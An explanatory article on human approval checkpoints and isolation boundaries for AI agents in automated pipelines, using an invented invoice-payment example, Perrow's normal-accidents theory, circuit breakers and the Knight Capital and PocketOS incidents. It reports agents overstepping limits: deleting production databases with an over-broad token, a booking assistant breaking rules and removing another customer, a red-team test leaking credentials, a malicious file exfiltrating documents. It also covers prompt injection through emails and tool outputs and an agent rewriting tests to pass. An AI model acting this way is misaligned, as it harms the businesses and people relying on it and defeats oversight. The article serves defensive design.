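# Human checkpoints and isolation boundaries for AI agents in automated pipelines

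## AI agents inside automated pipelines

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, choosing each step based on what it observes. The model is usually a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. The tools are ordinary software that runs a command, changes a record, sends a message or starts another program, and each request to use one is a tool call. Published definitions differ mainly in emphasis. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the language model as the component that selects actions toward a goal, while NIST (2026), the US standards institute, focuses on the consequences, describing agent systems as planning and taking autonomous actions that affect real-world systems.

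A pipeline is a chain of automated steps in which each step's output starts the next. Companies used pipelines to process orders or pay bills long before language models existed, and they now place agents inside them. A person reading a chatbot's answer can ignore a bad one, but an agent in a pipeline passes its output, including any errors, to another program, which acts on it. In guidance written with five partner agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, similarly distinguishes generative AI, which produces content for people to use, from agentic AI, which can plan and act without requiring human intervention.

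Two kinds of safeguard limit the damage from a faulty action. An isolation boundary is a technically enforced limit on what a component can read, change or contact. A human checkpoint is a defined point where a person can inspect, change, approve or stop the work.

### Fixed workflows and agents

A pipeline can use a language model without containing an agent. Anthropic's 2024 engineering guide, *Building effective agents*, distinguishes workflows, in which programmers set the code path in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. A program that sends each incoming email to a model, receives a category and files the message accordingly is a workflow, however capable the model is. An agent runs in a loop. The model receives a task and requests a tool call, the surrounding software executes the call and returns the result, and the model chooses its next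 action based on the result. The loop ends when the task is complete or it reaches a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

The guide recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they behave predictably, and reserves agents for problems whose steps cannot be known in advance. Agents are more flexible, but they cost more to run and their errors compound from step to step. Ge and colleagues note that an agent's path can also vary from run to run, which makes safeguards harder to design. In a fixed workflow, a designer can put a checkpoint between the fourth and fifth steps and know that every case will pass through it. An agent may produce the same outside effect by a route that skips the checkpoint, so the designer has to attach the checkpoint to the action itself, for example to every tool call that moves money.

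### A supplier-payment example

The following example is invented, and so are its figures. A company receives 1,000 supplier invoices a day, averaging 4,000 euros, and pays them through a pipeline of seven steps:

1. receive the email that carries the invoice;
2. extract the fields (supplier, amount, bank account, order number);
3. match the invoice to a purchase order;
4. update the supplier record;
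5. schedule the payment;
6. send the payment;
7. notify the supplier.

The company thus pays out 4 million euros a day. Without further safeguards, five of the 1,000 payments would be wrong, for example because they went to a fraudster's account or paid for goods that never arrived. The company would lose the full amount of each, or 20,000 euros a day at the average invoice size. A human review takes three minutes and costs 3 euros per invoice, so reviewing all 1,000 would take 50 hours and cost 3,000 euros a day. That is much less than the 20,000 euros lost, but the reviews save money only if the reviewers find enough of the five wrong payments.

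The company could build this pipeline as a fixed workflow or put an agent in charge. A fixed workflow would call a model only to extract the fields in step two, and ordinary code would do the matching and set aside any invoice that failed to match. An agent would instead investigate the mismatch. It might search earlier emails, find a message announcing new bank details, change the supplier record and schedule the payment. This saves an employee some tedious work if the message is genuine, but if it is forged, the agent has put false bank details into the company's own records, and the remaining steps send the money to that account.

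### What each safeguard covers

An isolation boundary limits the harm an agent's action can do, even if everyone misjudges the action. If an agent can read supplier records but not change them, and can schedule payments only to accounts already on file, a forged message with new bank details cannot redirect a payment, even if it would fool every employee. A human checkpoint, by contrast, depends on someone judging the action correctly. If the reviewer fails to recognise the proposed change of bank details as false, the full payment goes out.

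The engineering literature also separates isolation boundaries from human checkpoints. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) describes a sandbox, the most common form of boundary, as a controlled environment that limits what an agent can read, write and modify. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes a separate setting for each safeguard. One determines what the agent's commands can technically do, and the other determines when the agent must ask first. Users can combine the settings freely. For example, they can give the agent read-only access and have it never ask for approval, or let it edit freely inside one folder and ask before doing anything beyond it. They can also switch both off, which OpenAI advises against.

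Anthropic's experience with its own products shows how human checkpoints can fail. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approved roughly 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but the company also reports that users paid less attention to each request the more of them they saw. In a February 2026 test, a researcher playing the attacker persuaded an employee to start the agent with instructions that looked like routine work, and the agent sent login credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. The employee could hardly serve as the safeguard after being deceived. Anthropic concluded that only the agent's environment could prevent such a leak, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach and blocking the outgoing transfer.

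Isolation boundaries don't stop harm done through permitted actions. A third party showed Anthropic that a malicious file could lead Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, to send a user's documents to a stranger's account. The sandbox worked as designed, but the documents left through a service that Cowork has to contact to function. Allowing an agent to contact a service therefore amounts to allowing it to use everything the service offers. The equivalent in the invoice pipeline is a bill from a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived. The account is on file and the amount is ordinary, so a cap of, for example, 10,000 euros per payment would let it through, but someone who knows that the delivery failed can stop it.

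In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. An isolation boundary limiting the assistant to its user's own bookings would have prevented the removal, even with no one monitoring the assistant. The boundary might not have prevented the early reservations, because those were the user's own. Requiring the assistant to ask the user before making them could have helped, if the user knew the rule and cared about it.

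Human checkpoints and isolation boundaries also affect each other. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, the number of permission requests fell by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that the sandbox already confined. With fewer requests to review, people may give each one more attention. But in products where an approval lets an action leave the sandbox, a careless approval removes the boundary for that action. A boundary is independent of the user's judgement only if the user cannot grant exceptions to it. Anthropic built the first version of Cowork on that principle, reasoning that the typical office worker cannot be expected to evaluate technical commands.

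Government agencies recommend both safeguards. In May, CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, released joint guidance from the six agencies, which recommends that organisations deny agents broad or unrestricted access and maintain robust oversight. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that organisations should introduce agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks, which would hardly include work in a pipeline that pays out 4 million euros a day.

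Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through its API. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. These numbers are a weak guide to the invoice case because Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and almost half of them were for software engineering, while no more than a few percent were for finance. Most mistakes in code can be corrected before anyone outside the company notices, but the invoice pipeline sends out payments 1,000 times a day.

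### Four forms of checkpoint

Checkpoints differ in when the person decides and what the pipeline does in the meantime. Zhou and colleagues list three common patterns: approval before an action, review after it, and escalation when a warning sign appears. A fourth pattern is interrupting work in progress.

An approval gate is a checkpoint where the pipeline waits before an action until someone approves or rejects it. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) describes a design for business processes in which the software saves the state of the case, pauses, records the reviewer's decision and comments, and resumes from the saved state. A paused case can never finish if its state isn't saved, and without a gate the system can mark a case as complete when a reviewer would have decided otherwise. In the invoice pipeline, a gate before step six would show an employee the invoice, the order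 and the receiving account before the money leaves the company. The drawback is that the gate would delay the 995 correct payments as well as the five wrong ones.

When a person reviews an agent's action afterward, the agent can proceed without delay, but the review helps only to the extent that someone can still correct the errors it finds. An employee who checks the morning's changes to supplier records at noon can correct a false bank account before payments go out that afternoon. If the employee doesn't check until the next day, after the payments have gone out, they learn what the company has lost and may prevent it from happening again.

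Escalation means that an agent works alone until a warning sign causes the system to send a decision to a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule for when to escalate: if *p* < *τ*, if the action is irreversible, or if its cost exceeds *B*. Here *p* is the estimated probability that the action will succeed, *τ* is the lowest acceptable value of *p*, and *B* is the most that the agent may spend on its own. The invoice example shows two problems with this rule. A well-made forgery may leave *p* high, so the first condition misses the forgeries that look convincing. The second condition escalates too many decisions. The book counts purchases as irreversible, and if payments to suppliers also count, a person has to review all 1,000 of them every day, just as with an approval gate.

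*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) distinguishes checkpoints that designers fix in advance from requests for review that arise while the system runs. These requests occur when the agent asks for help or when the program coordinating the steps detects unusual behaviour or mounting cost. The paper warns that frequent or hurried requests can lower the quality of review. If a system sends an alert but carries on without waiting for an answer, nobody gets to decide whether it should continue. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), escalation suspends the agent until an answer arrives, though the answer may come from a more highly authorised agent instead of a person.

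A person watching an agent work can interrupt it without waiting for the agent to request approval. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops), compared with around 9% for experienced users. The share of sessions in which people let every action through automatically also rose with experience, from roughly 20% to over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring and intervening. That is plausible, although experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which people interrupt more often anyway. The finding transfers poorly to the invoice pipeline, because a developer sits in front of the coding agent and has a stake in its work, while nobody would normally watch 1,000 invoices being processed. The company running the pipeline would have to assign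 someone to watch, and that person would have to stop the agent before step six.

### The design questions

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI combines the two safeguards for its own coding agent. The agent works inside a bounded environment, performs low-risk everyday actions without friction, and stops for review before higher-risk ones. Few would dispute this principle, but it leaves most design decisions open.

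A company with the invoice pipeline has to decide what to separate: whether the component that reads emails from strangers should also be able to change supplier records, and whether a component that does either should be able to reach the bank. It also has to decide which actions to gate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests starting from the decision that turns proposed work into an outside effect. In this pipeline, that could be sending the payment, or the earlier change to the record that sets where the payment goes.

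The company must also decide who reviews the agent's work. The same work advises naming the person or role that owns the decision, because otherwise no one is accountable for the verdict on an escalation. The reviewer could be, for example, an accounts clerk, a manager or a second model, which differ in knowledge, cost and the number of invoices they can examine in a day. The company must then settle how much autonomy to allow, meaning how much the agent decides and does between one human decision and the next. It might handle a single invoice, a morning's batch, or everything until something looks wrong.

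## Why faults spread through a pipeline, and how engineers separate fragile systems

Coupling is how quickly a fault or delay in one part of a system affects the others. The supplier-payment pipeline is tightly coupled if the software sends each payment seconds after the agent schedules it, because false bank details entered in step four then cost the company money before anyone can look at the record. If the software holds payments until four in the afternoon, the coupling is looser because an employee has several hours to notice the false details.

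### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his own theory, classifies systems by two properties. One is interactive complexity, the extent to which parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. It rises when parts share a component, feed their output back to an earlier stage, or report their condition only indirectly. The other property is tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system the steps cannot wait, they have to run in a fixed order, and there is little slack in supplies or staff. A system can have either property without the other:

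| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear interactions | Assembly line | Dam |
| Complex interactions | University | Nuclear power plant |

A failure in a dam is easy to understand, but it makes other parts fail before anyone can contain it. A university has many unplanned interactions but survives them because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher and delay or retract a mistaken decision.

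Perrow claims that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Nothing people build is perfect, so small failures always occur. In a complex system, two or more of them can combine in a way nobody anticipated and defeat the safeguards. Tight coupling then lets the damage spread before operators understand it. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even though they are rare.

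Perrow's model case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where four failures coincided. Three of them had happened before, and the staff could have handled any of the four alone. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made the situation worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted. Perrow concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign such systems if their failure could kill hundreds of people.

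The theory covers fewer accidents than its name suggests. Perrow regards the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as avoidable results of large mistakes, and he considers preventable component failures far more common than system accidents. Bourrier (2011) also notes that the theory fits few accidents. The claim that accidents are inevitable is hard to test, because a plant that has run safely for forty years may still have one. The two properties are more useful than this claim to someone designing a payment pipeline, because they help predict where a small fault will become a large one.

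They also affect who should be able to intervene. Tight coupling favours central control, because the response has to be immediate and only people at the top of the organisation see the whole system, but complexity favours local control, because only the people close to the work can understand an unexpected interaction. Perrow found no clear way to have both without massive redesign. At the invoice company, for example, the finance manager can halt all payments but may not know why one supplier's record looks odd, while the clerk who knows the supplier may have no authority to halt anything.

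### The reply from high-reliability research

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) studies three organisations that run hazardous operations with very few failures: an electricity company's grid management, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. A carrier replaces almost its entire crew about every forty months, and many of the people on its deck are young and inexperienced. The paper attributes the carriers' performance partly to constant training on board, in which nearly everyone both teaches and learns. It also reports that authority on the flight deck does not strictly follow rank. Even the lowest-ranked sailor has a duty to suspend flight operations when circumstances require it, without asking a superior, and the Navy does not penalise sailors who turn out to be wrong.

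The Navy's losses fell from 776 aircraft in 1954 to seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. These are totals, not rates per flight, and aircraft and landing systems changed along with the training.

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that these cases do not refute Perrow, because the systems are not tightly coupled. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it by dividing the airspace into sectors, restricting handovers between them, and requiring enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake in time. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, acknowledges that the researchers observed subunits that may not represent the whole organisation.

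The invoice company can still copy the Navy's rule about stopping by letting any employee who sees payments going wrong halt step six, and by promising not to penalise false alarms. A mistaken halt would do little damage, because a payment that goes out an hour late rarely harms anyone. The Navy's training would be harder to copy, because a clerk who looks at the payment run between other tasks gets far less practice than a carrier crew.

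Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents* also argues that added warnings and safety devices make a system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant flow, and part of the core melted.

Dulac and colleagues accept this criticism of redundancy, the practice of adding backup parts, but object that Perrow treats redundancy as the only engineering remedy. Designers can also remove a hazard, loosen a connection, or install an interlock, which makes an action impossible until some condition holds. These measures often make a system simpler. In the invoice pipeline, a second model that rereads every invoice would be redundancy, and someone would have to resolve its disagreements with the first.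 Removing the agent's permission to change bank details adds no part that could fail.

### The arithmetic of a chain

A pipeline can be unreliable even if every step is quite reliable. Suppose each of the seven steps in the invoice pipeline succeeds 99% of the time. The probability that an invoice passes through all seven without a fault is

0.99⁷ ≈ 0.932,

or 93.2%, so about 68 of the 1,000 daily invoices meet at least one fault. For the whole pipeline to reach 99%, each step would have to succeed about 99.86% of the time. An agent can make the chain much longer. If it needs 20 tool calls to resolve a mismatch, and each succeeds 99% of the time, it gets through without a fault in only 82% of cases. The formula ignores the agent's ability to notice and repair some of its own errors, so the final results may be better than that.

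Not every fault causes a wrong payment. If the software misreads an order number in step two, the invoice will usually fail to match in step three, and a failed notification in step seven does not misdirect any money. The example can therefore assume five wrong payments despite 68 faults a day.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps fail independently, so that a fault in one step doesn't change the chance of a fault in another. If that assumption is false but each step still fails on 1% of invoices, the number of affected invoices could range from 10, if the same ten fail at every step, to 70, if no invoice fails twice. The estimate of 68 is therefore close to the worst possible average.

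The average is a poor guide to the worst day, however. Suppose every step works perfectly on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day a bad software update makes all of them fail on every invoice. Each step still succeeds 99% of the time in the long run, but on that one day the company has 1,000 faulty invoices, and up to 4 million euros could go to the wrong accounts before anyone stops the payments.

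Safeguards are also weaker when they depend on the same thing. Two checks that each miss 10% of wrong payments will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent. But if both compare the invoice with the same false supplier record, the second check won't catch the error either. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted on the website Farnam Street, uses the term "common-mode error" for a fault that makes all the components fail. Two reviews by the same language model may also have this weakness, because the model can make the same mistake twice.

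### Queues and bulkheads

Engineers decouple a system by changing the connections between its parts so that a fault or delay spreads more slowly or cannot spread at all. One way is to add a buffer, a reserve that absorbs disturbances. In software the usual buffer is a queue, a list of waiting work between two steps. The earlier step adds items and carries on, and the later step takes them off at its own pace. In *Circuit Breaker*, the software engineer Martin Fowler (2014) gives the example of a card service being unavailable, in which case a program can queue a credit card authorisation to deal with later.

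In the invoice pipeline, a queue before step six would keep a failure at the bank from stopping the earlier steps. If 100 invoices arrive per hour and the bank's system is down for two hours, 200 payments wait. To catch up, the company then has to send payments faster than invoices arrive. If it can send 125 an hour, the backlog shrinks by 25 an hour and takes eight hours to clear. The queue also gives people time to check payments before they go out, but if nobody does, a wrong payment will still go out, just later.

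A bulkhead is a wall that divides a ship's hull into watertight compartments, so that a leak floods one compartment instead of sinking the ship. Programmers use the word for splitting a shared resource into separate pools. Suppose the invoice software can handle 20 requests at a time, and the service that notifies suppliers becomes very slow. Requests waiting for that service can fill all 20 places, and payments stop even though the bank is working normally. If notifications can never occupy more than five places, only notifications stop. The drawback is that requests waiting for one pool cannot use idle places in another.

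The company can divide its money in the same way. If the pipeline pays from a separate account without an overdraft, and the company transfers only the day's expected total into it each morning, a malfunctioning pipeline cannot spend more than the account holds. This reduces the blast radius, which is everything that one faulty action or component can damage.

In *normal accidents*, Michael Nygard (2007), who popularised bulkheads and circuit breakers among programmers, connects such problems in software to Perrow's theory. He describes interactive complexity as internal links that operators cannot see and that let one cause have several effects. The shared pool of 20 places is such a link, since nothing in the seven listed steps suggests that a slow notification could block a payment. Engineers at Slack met a similar problem in the pipeline that tests and releases their code. Enlarging one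 service to handle peak load caused failures in another, and they eventually introduced circuit breakers that postpone or drop requests.

### Circuit breakers

A software circuit breaker sits between a program and a service that the program calls. Its name comes from the electrical device, so "closed" means that requests can flow. Fowler describes three states:

- **Closed.** Requests pass through to the service. The breaker counts failures, and a success resets the count to zero.
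- **Open.** After a set number of failures, five in Fowler's sample code, the breaker stops contacting the service and immediately returns an error to every caller.
- **Half-open.** After a waiting period, the breaker lets a trial request through. If the request succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the waiting period starts again.

Without a breaker, callers waste time on a service that is down, and their repeated attempts can keep it down. Marc Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, points out that programs often retry because a service is overloaded, and that the retries add to the load. Retrying a payment can also mean paying twice, because a request that seems to have failed may have reached the bank. The company should therefore give each payment a unique number so the bank can recognise a repeat.

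Fowler recommends different thresholds for different errors, such as ten for timeouts and three for failed connections, and advises against counting errors expected in normal operation. He also recommends letting staff open or close the breaker themselves. The breaker can then serve as a human checkpoint, because an employee can halt payments that look suspicious even though the bank is accepting all of them.

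Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, objects that a breaker can turn a partial failure into a complete one. He imagines a database that splits its records among three groups of machines by the first letter of the customer's name (A to H, I to R, and S to Z). A convention for people named Aaron overloads the first group, while the other two work normally. If a breaker in front of the whole database opens, Jane and Tracy lose access to records that are still available, but if it stays closed, it does nothing about the overload. To block only the requests that would fail, the breaker would have to predict the outcome of each one, and callers usually know too little about how a service works internally to do that.

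The invoice company would face this problem if it paid through two banks and one of them failed. A single breaker for all payments would stop payments through both banks. A separate breaker for each bank would stop only payments through the failed one, but the company would have to set and maintain more thresholds. In a follow-up post, *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, Brooker (2022) reports another suggestion from readers, to have the breaker block only retries and let first attempts through.

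His objection is strongest for services that people need at all times. But a late payment usually costs less than a wrong one, so a company may prefer to stop its whole payment system while it investigates. A more serious limitation for payments is that breakers usually count errors, and the software records a payment to a fraudster's account as a success.

### Adapters, staged releases and independent safety systems

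Companies often depend on old accounting software that nobody wants to modify. An adapter layer is a program that sits between the old system and newer software. It accepts a small set of requests, checks them, translates them into the old system's format and translates the answers back. An agent connected through an adapter might be able to look up an order or propose a payment, but not write arbitrary data into the accounting database. This works only if the agent has no other way into the database. An adapter can also introduce its own faults. If it misreads the European notation 4.000,00 as four euros, for example, it will corrupt many invoices in the same way.

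In a staged release, engineers install a new version on a small part of the system, compare its results with those of the old version, and install it more widely if the results are good. A bad version then affects fewer cases, but the trial has to be large enough to reveal the problem. Suppose a new version of the invoice agent doubles the number of wrong payments from five to ten per 1,000. A trial with 100 invoices would produce one wrong payment on average, and there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that it would produce none. Some wrong payments are also discovered only weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money.

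An independent safety system protects against a failure of the controller itself. In a chemical plant, for example, engineers can separate the controller that runs the process from the system that shuts the process down, and give the shutdown system its own sensors and valves. The controller can then fail completely without disabling the shutdown system.

For the invoice pipeline, the equivalent would be a small program that has the only login for the bank. Before sending a payment, it checks that the account is on its own list of suppliers and that the payment keeps the day's total within a limit. If either check fails, it refuses the payment. This needs only ordinary code, not a language model. The program's data must also be independent of the agent. If it reads a supplier table that the agent can edit, false bank details that the agent accepted will also pass the program's check.

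### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost control of its trading software for about 45 minutes, which ultimately cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the failure. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The software split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the market. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting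 that had once switched Power Peg on.

Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work. Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

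Once trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete. From 212 customer orders, it generated more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The technology staff looked for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running Power Peg too. By the end, Knight had unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. The losses nearly bankrupted the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

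The SEC found that Knight lacked several controls that could have limited the damage. The company did not compare the orders leaving the software with those entering it. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades accumulated, but no software enforced it. Its main risk monitor did not display the limits, so it depended on a person who knew them to watch the screen. The monitor's reports also became inaccurate when trading was heavy. Staff had no procedure that told them when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, whereas a sailor on a carrier deck has both the authority and the duty to stop operations.

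Knight's failure fits Perrow's theory only in part. It took several decisions, made years apart, to cause it, and the staff's response made it worse, as at Three Mile Island. But the SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the failure, so it was hardly inevitable. Tight coupling explains the size of the loss better than its cause. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute while the software ran, which left little time to find the error.

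An automatic limit at the last point before the market is one kind of decoupling that would have helped Knight, because it would have worked without anyone knowing the cause of the fault. Knight's unenforced $2 million limit was less than a thousandth of the position the firm eventually built up. US rules already required brokers to have controls at that point, and Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. A circuit breaker that counted errors, by contrast, would not have tripped, because the trades were going through. The staged release also did not expose the missed server, probably because the exchange programme that used the new setting had not yet begun.

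Knight had received a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that system but did not broadly examine whether its others could send erroneous orders. For the invoice company, the corresponding control would compare payments with approved invoices throughout the day and automatically stop payments if their number or total value exceeded that of the approved invoices.

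### Why an agent is harder to separate

Decoupling methods were easier to design for components that fail in familiar ways. An ordinary program that cannot reach the bank stops or returns an error, and it tries again only if a programmer told it to. An agent may wait or report the problem, but it may also look for another way to complete the task. The gym-booking assistant that got around the limit on advance reservations did this, as did the agent that deleted data at the software company PocketOS.

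Suppose the invoice pipeline refuses any payment above 10,000 euros, and a genuine supplier sends an invoice for 15,000. A conventional program would set the invoice aside. An agent might schedule two payments of 7,500 euros, each within the limit. It could do this without any harmful intention, because splitting the payment is a reasonable way to pay the supplier if the agent does not understand the purpose of the limit. A cap on the total paid to each supplier would prevent this. The US rule that Knight violated similarly requires limits on orders in aggregate as well as individually.

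An agent also makes the pipeline more complex in Perrow's sense. The fixed workflow has one sequence of steps, which a designer can test. An agent that makes five calls with six tools to choose from can follow 6⁵, or 7,776, sequences. Most of these may be useless or harmless, but the designer cannot examine them all and may not foresee which one will connect a stranger's email to a supplier's bank details.

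The agent's flexibility also has benefits. Perrow lists alternative methods and easy substitutions among the characteristics of loosely coupled systems, and he credits operators with finding ways around failures that engineers never planned for. An agent that finds a missing order number in an earlier email keeps a small fault from delaying a payment. The company wants the agent to work around a missing order number but not a payment limit, and the agent may have trouble telling the two kinds of obstacle apart.

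An instruction to stop after every refusal may help, but only if the agent follows it. The separation is more dependable if the surrounding software ends the agent's run after a refused payment and sends the invoice to an employee. Like a checkpoint, a circuit breaker has to cover every route to the same effect, including a direct login to the bank. If the independent payment program has the only bank login, stopping that program leaves the agent with no way to send money.

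## Limiting what an agent can reach

The company withholds a credential from the agent by giving the bank login only to the payment program. An isolation boundary can also restrict files, network connections, data and contact with other agents. The agent that matches invoices needs to read the order database but not the payroll files, and it has no reason to contact arbitrary websites. It can work with one supplier's records at a time, and it can propose payments to the payment program without being able to change that program.

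Credentials need particular care. A program usually identifies itself to an online service with a token, a string of characters that works like a password. The service accepts the token from anyone who presents it, and the token's scope determines what the holder may do. An agent that finds a token in a forgotten file can therefore do everything the token allows, even if the company never meant the agent to have it.

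### Instructions and enforced limits

A company can forbid an agent to change bank details by writing this rule in its prompt, the text that the model receives with its task. The model will usually comply, but nothing stops it if it misreads the situation or a forged email convinces it that this case is an exception. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, point out that many products rely on such written rules. They consider these rules no better than a promise to behave, because the agent interprets them with the same abilities that an attacker may already be manipulating.

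An enforced limit works outside the model. If an agent may read only one project folder, ordinary software can check every file request against that rule, and the result doesn't depend on how convincing the agent's reasons sound.

The operating system, the network or the receiving service can limit what an agent reaches. An operating system can keep a program out of a folder, and a network filter can block every address except a few approved ones. Neither can normally distinguish a balance enquiry from a payment, because both requests travel over the same encrypted connection to the bank. The bank, or a program placed in front of it, can read the request and the amount, so limits on payments belong there.

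The agent must also be unable to change the limit. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to make a payment program reject invalid account numbers. Automatic tests help decide whether the company accepts the new code, and an agent that could rewrite a test could make its own code pass. The agent therefore has no write access to the tests or to the list of approved software libraries, and a further check confirms that the tests are unchanged.

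Wang and colleagues examined 21 production agent systems in April 2026. Sixteen let users configure limits on things like folders, services or network access, and 14 let users write policies, often in ordinary language. That same month, an agent with written safety rules deleted a company's database.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, which customers were using. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. Mahmoud Abdelwahab responded for Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both accounts come from companies that had a reputation to protect.

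The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login details. Without asking anyone, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. It found a token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The agent sent a single delete request, and Railway's software carried it out without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

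When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. It also quoted a rule from its instructions against running destructive commands the user had not requested. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. But the rule was written about commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, so the model would have had to infer that it also applied to storage volumes.

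Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so PocketOS lost access to both its data and the backups. The newest other copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

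On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the deleted data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that the restoration appeared complete. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but it carried out deletions requested by a program immediately. On 1 May Railway (2026) announced that the 48-hour delay now applied to both.

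The accounts conflict on several points. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, though he concedes that the creation steps did not make this option obvious and that the easiest route produced too broad a token. Crane believed the backups were gone, but Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data, which contradicts Railway's account and seems inconsistent with Crane's announcement.

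A Mondaq legal commentary calls the delete request "unauthenticated", but Crane and Abdelwahab both show that it carried a valid token. Railway authenticated the request, but the token's permissions were too broad. A token restricted to the staging environment could not have deleted the production volume, and the agent could not have used the broad token if PocketOS had kept it out of the agent's reach. Separate backups would not have prevented the deletion, but they would have shortened the disruption. Darren Guccione, head of the security company Keeper Security, also calls the incident an access control failure, as quoted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*.

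Wang and colleagues describe a similar case from July 2025, also without an attacker, in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database. They trace the deletion to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to production during a development task.

### Five boundaries

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, classify failures by the boundary at which separation first breaks down. Their survey, from July 2026, distinguishes five boundaries, shown here with invented failures from the invoice pipeline:

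| Boundary | What should hold | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| User–agent | A user's request cannot override the company's rules | A clerk's message talks the agent out of a payment rule |
| Agent–tool | A tool's output is information, not a command | The order database returns a comment, and the agent follows it as an instruction |
| Agent–execution | Something can check a decision before it takes effect | The agent finds a password and changes a supplier record directly |
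| Agent–agent | One agent's message does not control another agent | The payment agent accepts "already approved" from the matching agent without verifying it |
| System–environment | Outside content has no authority | The agent obeys a sentence in a supplier's email |

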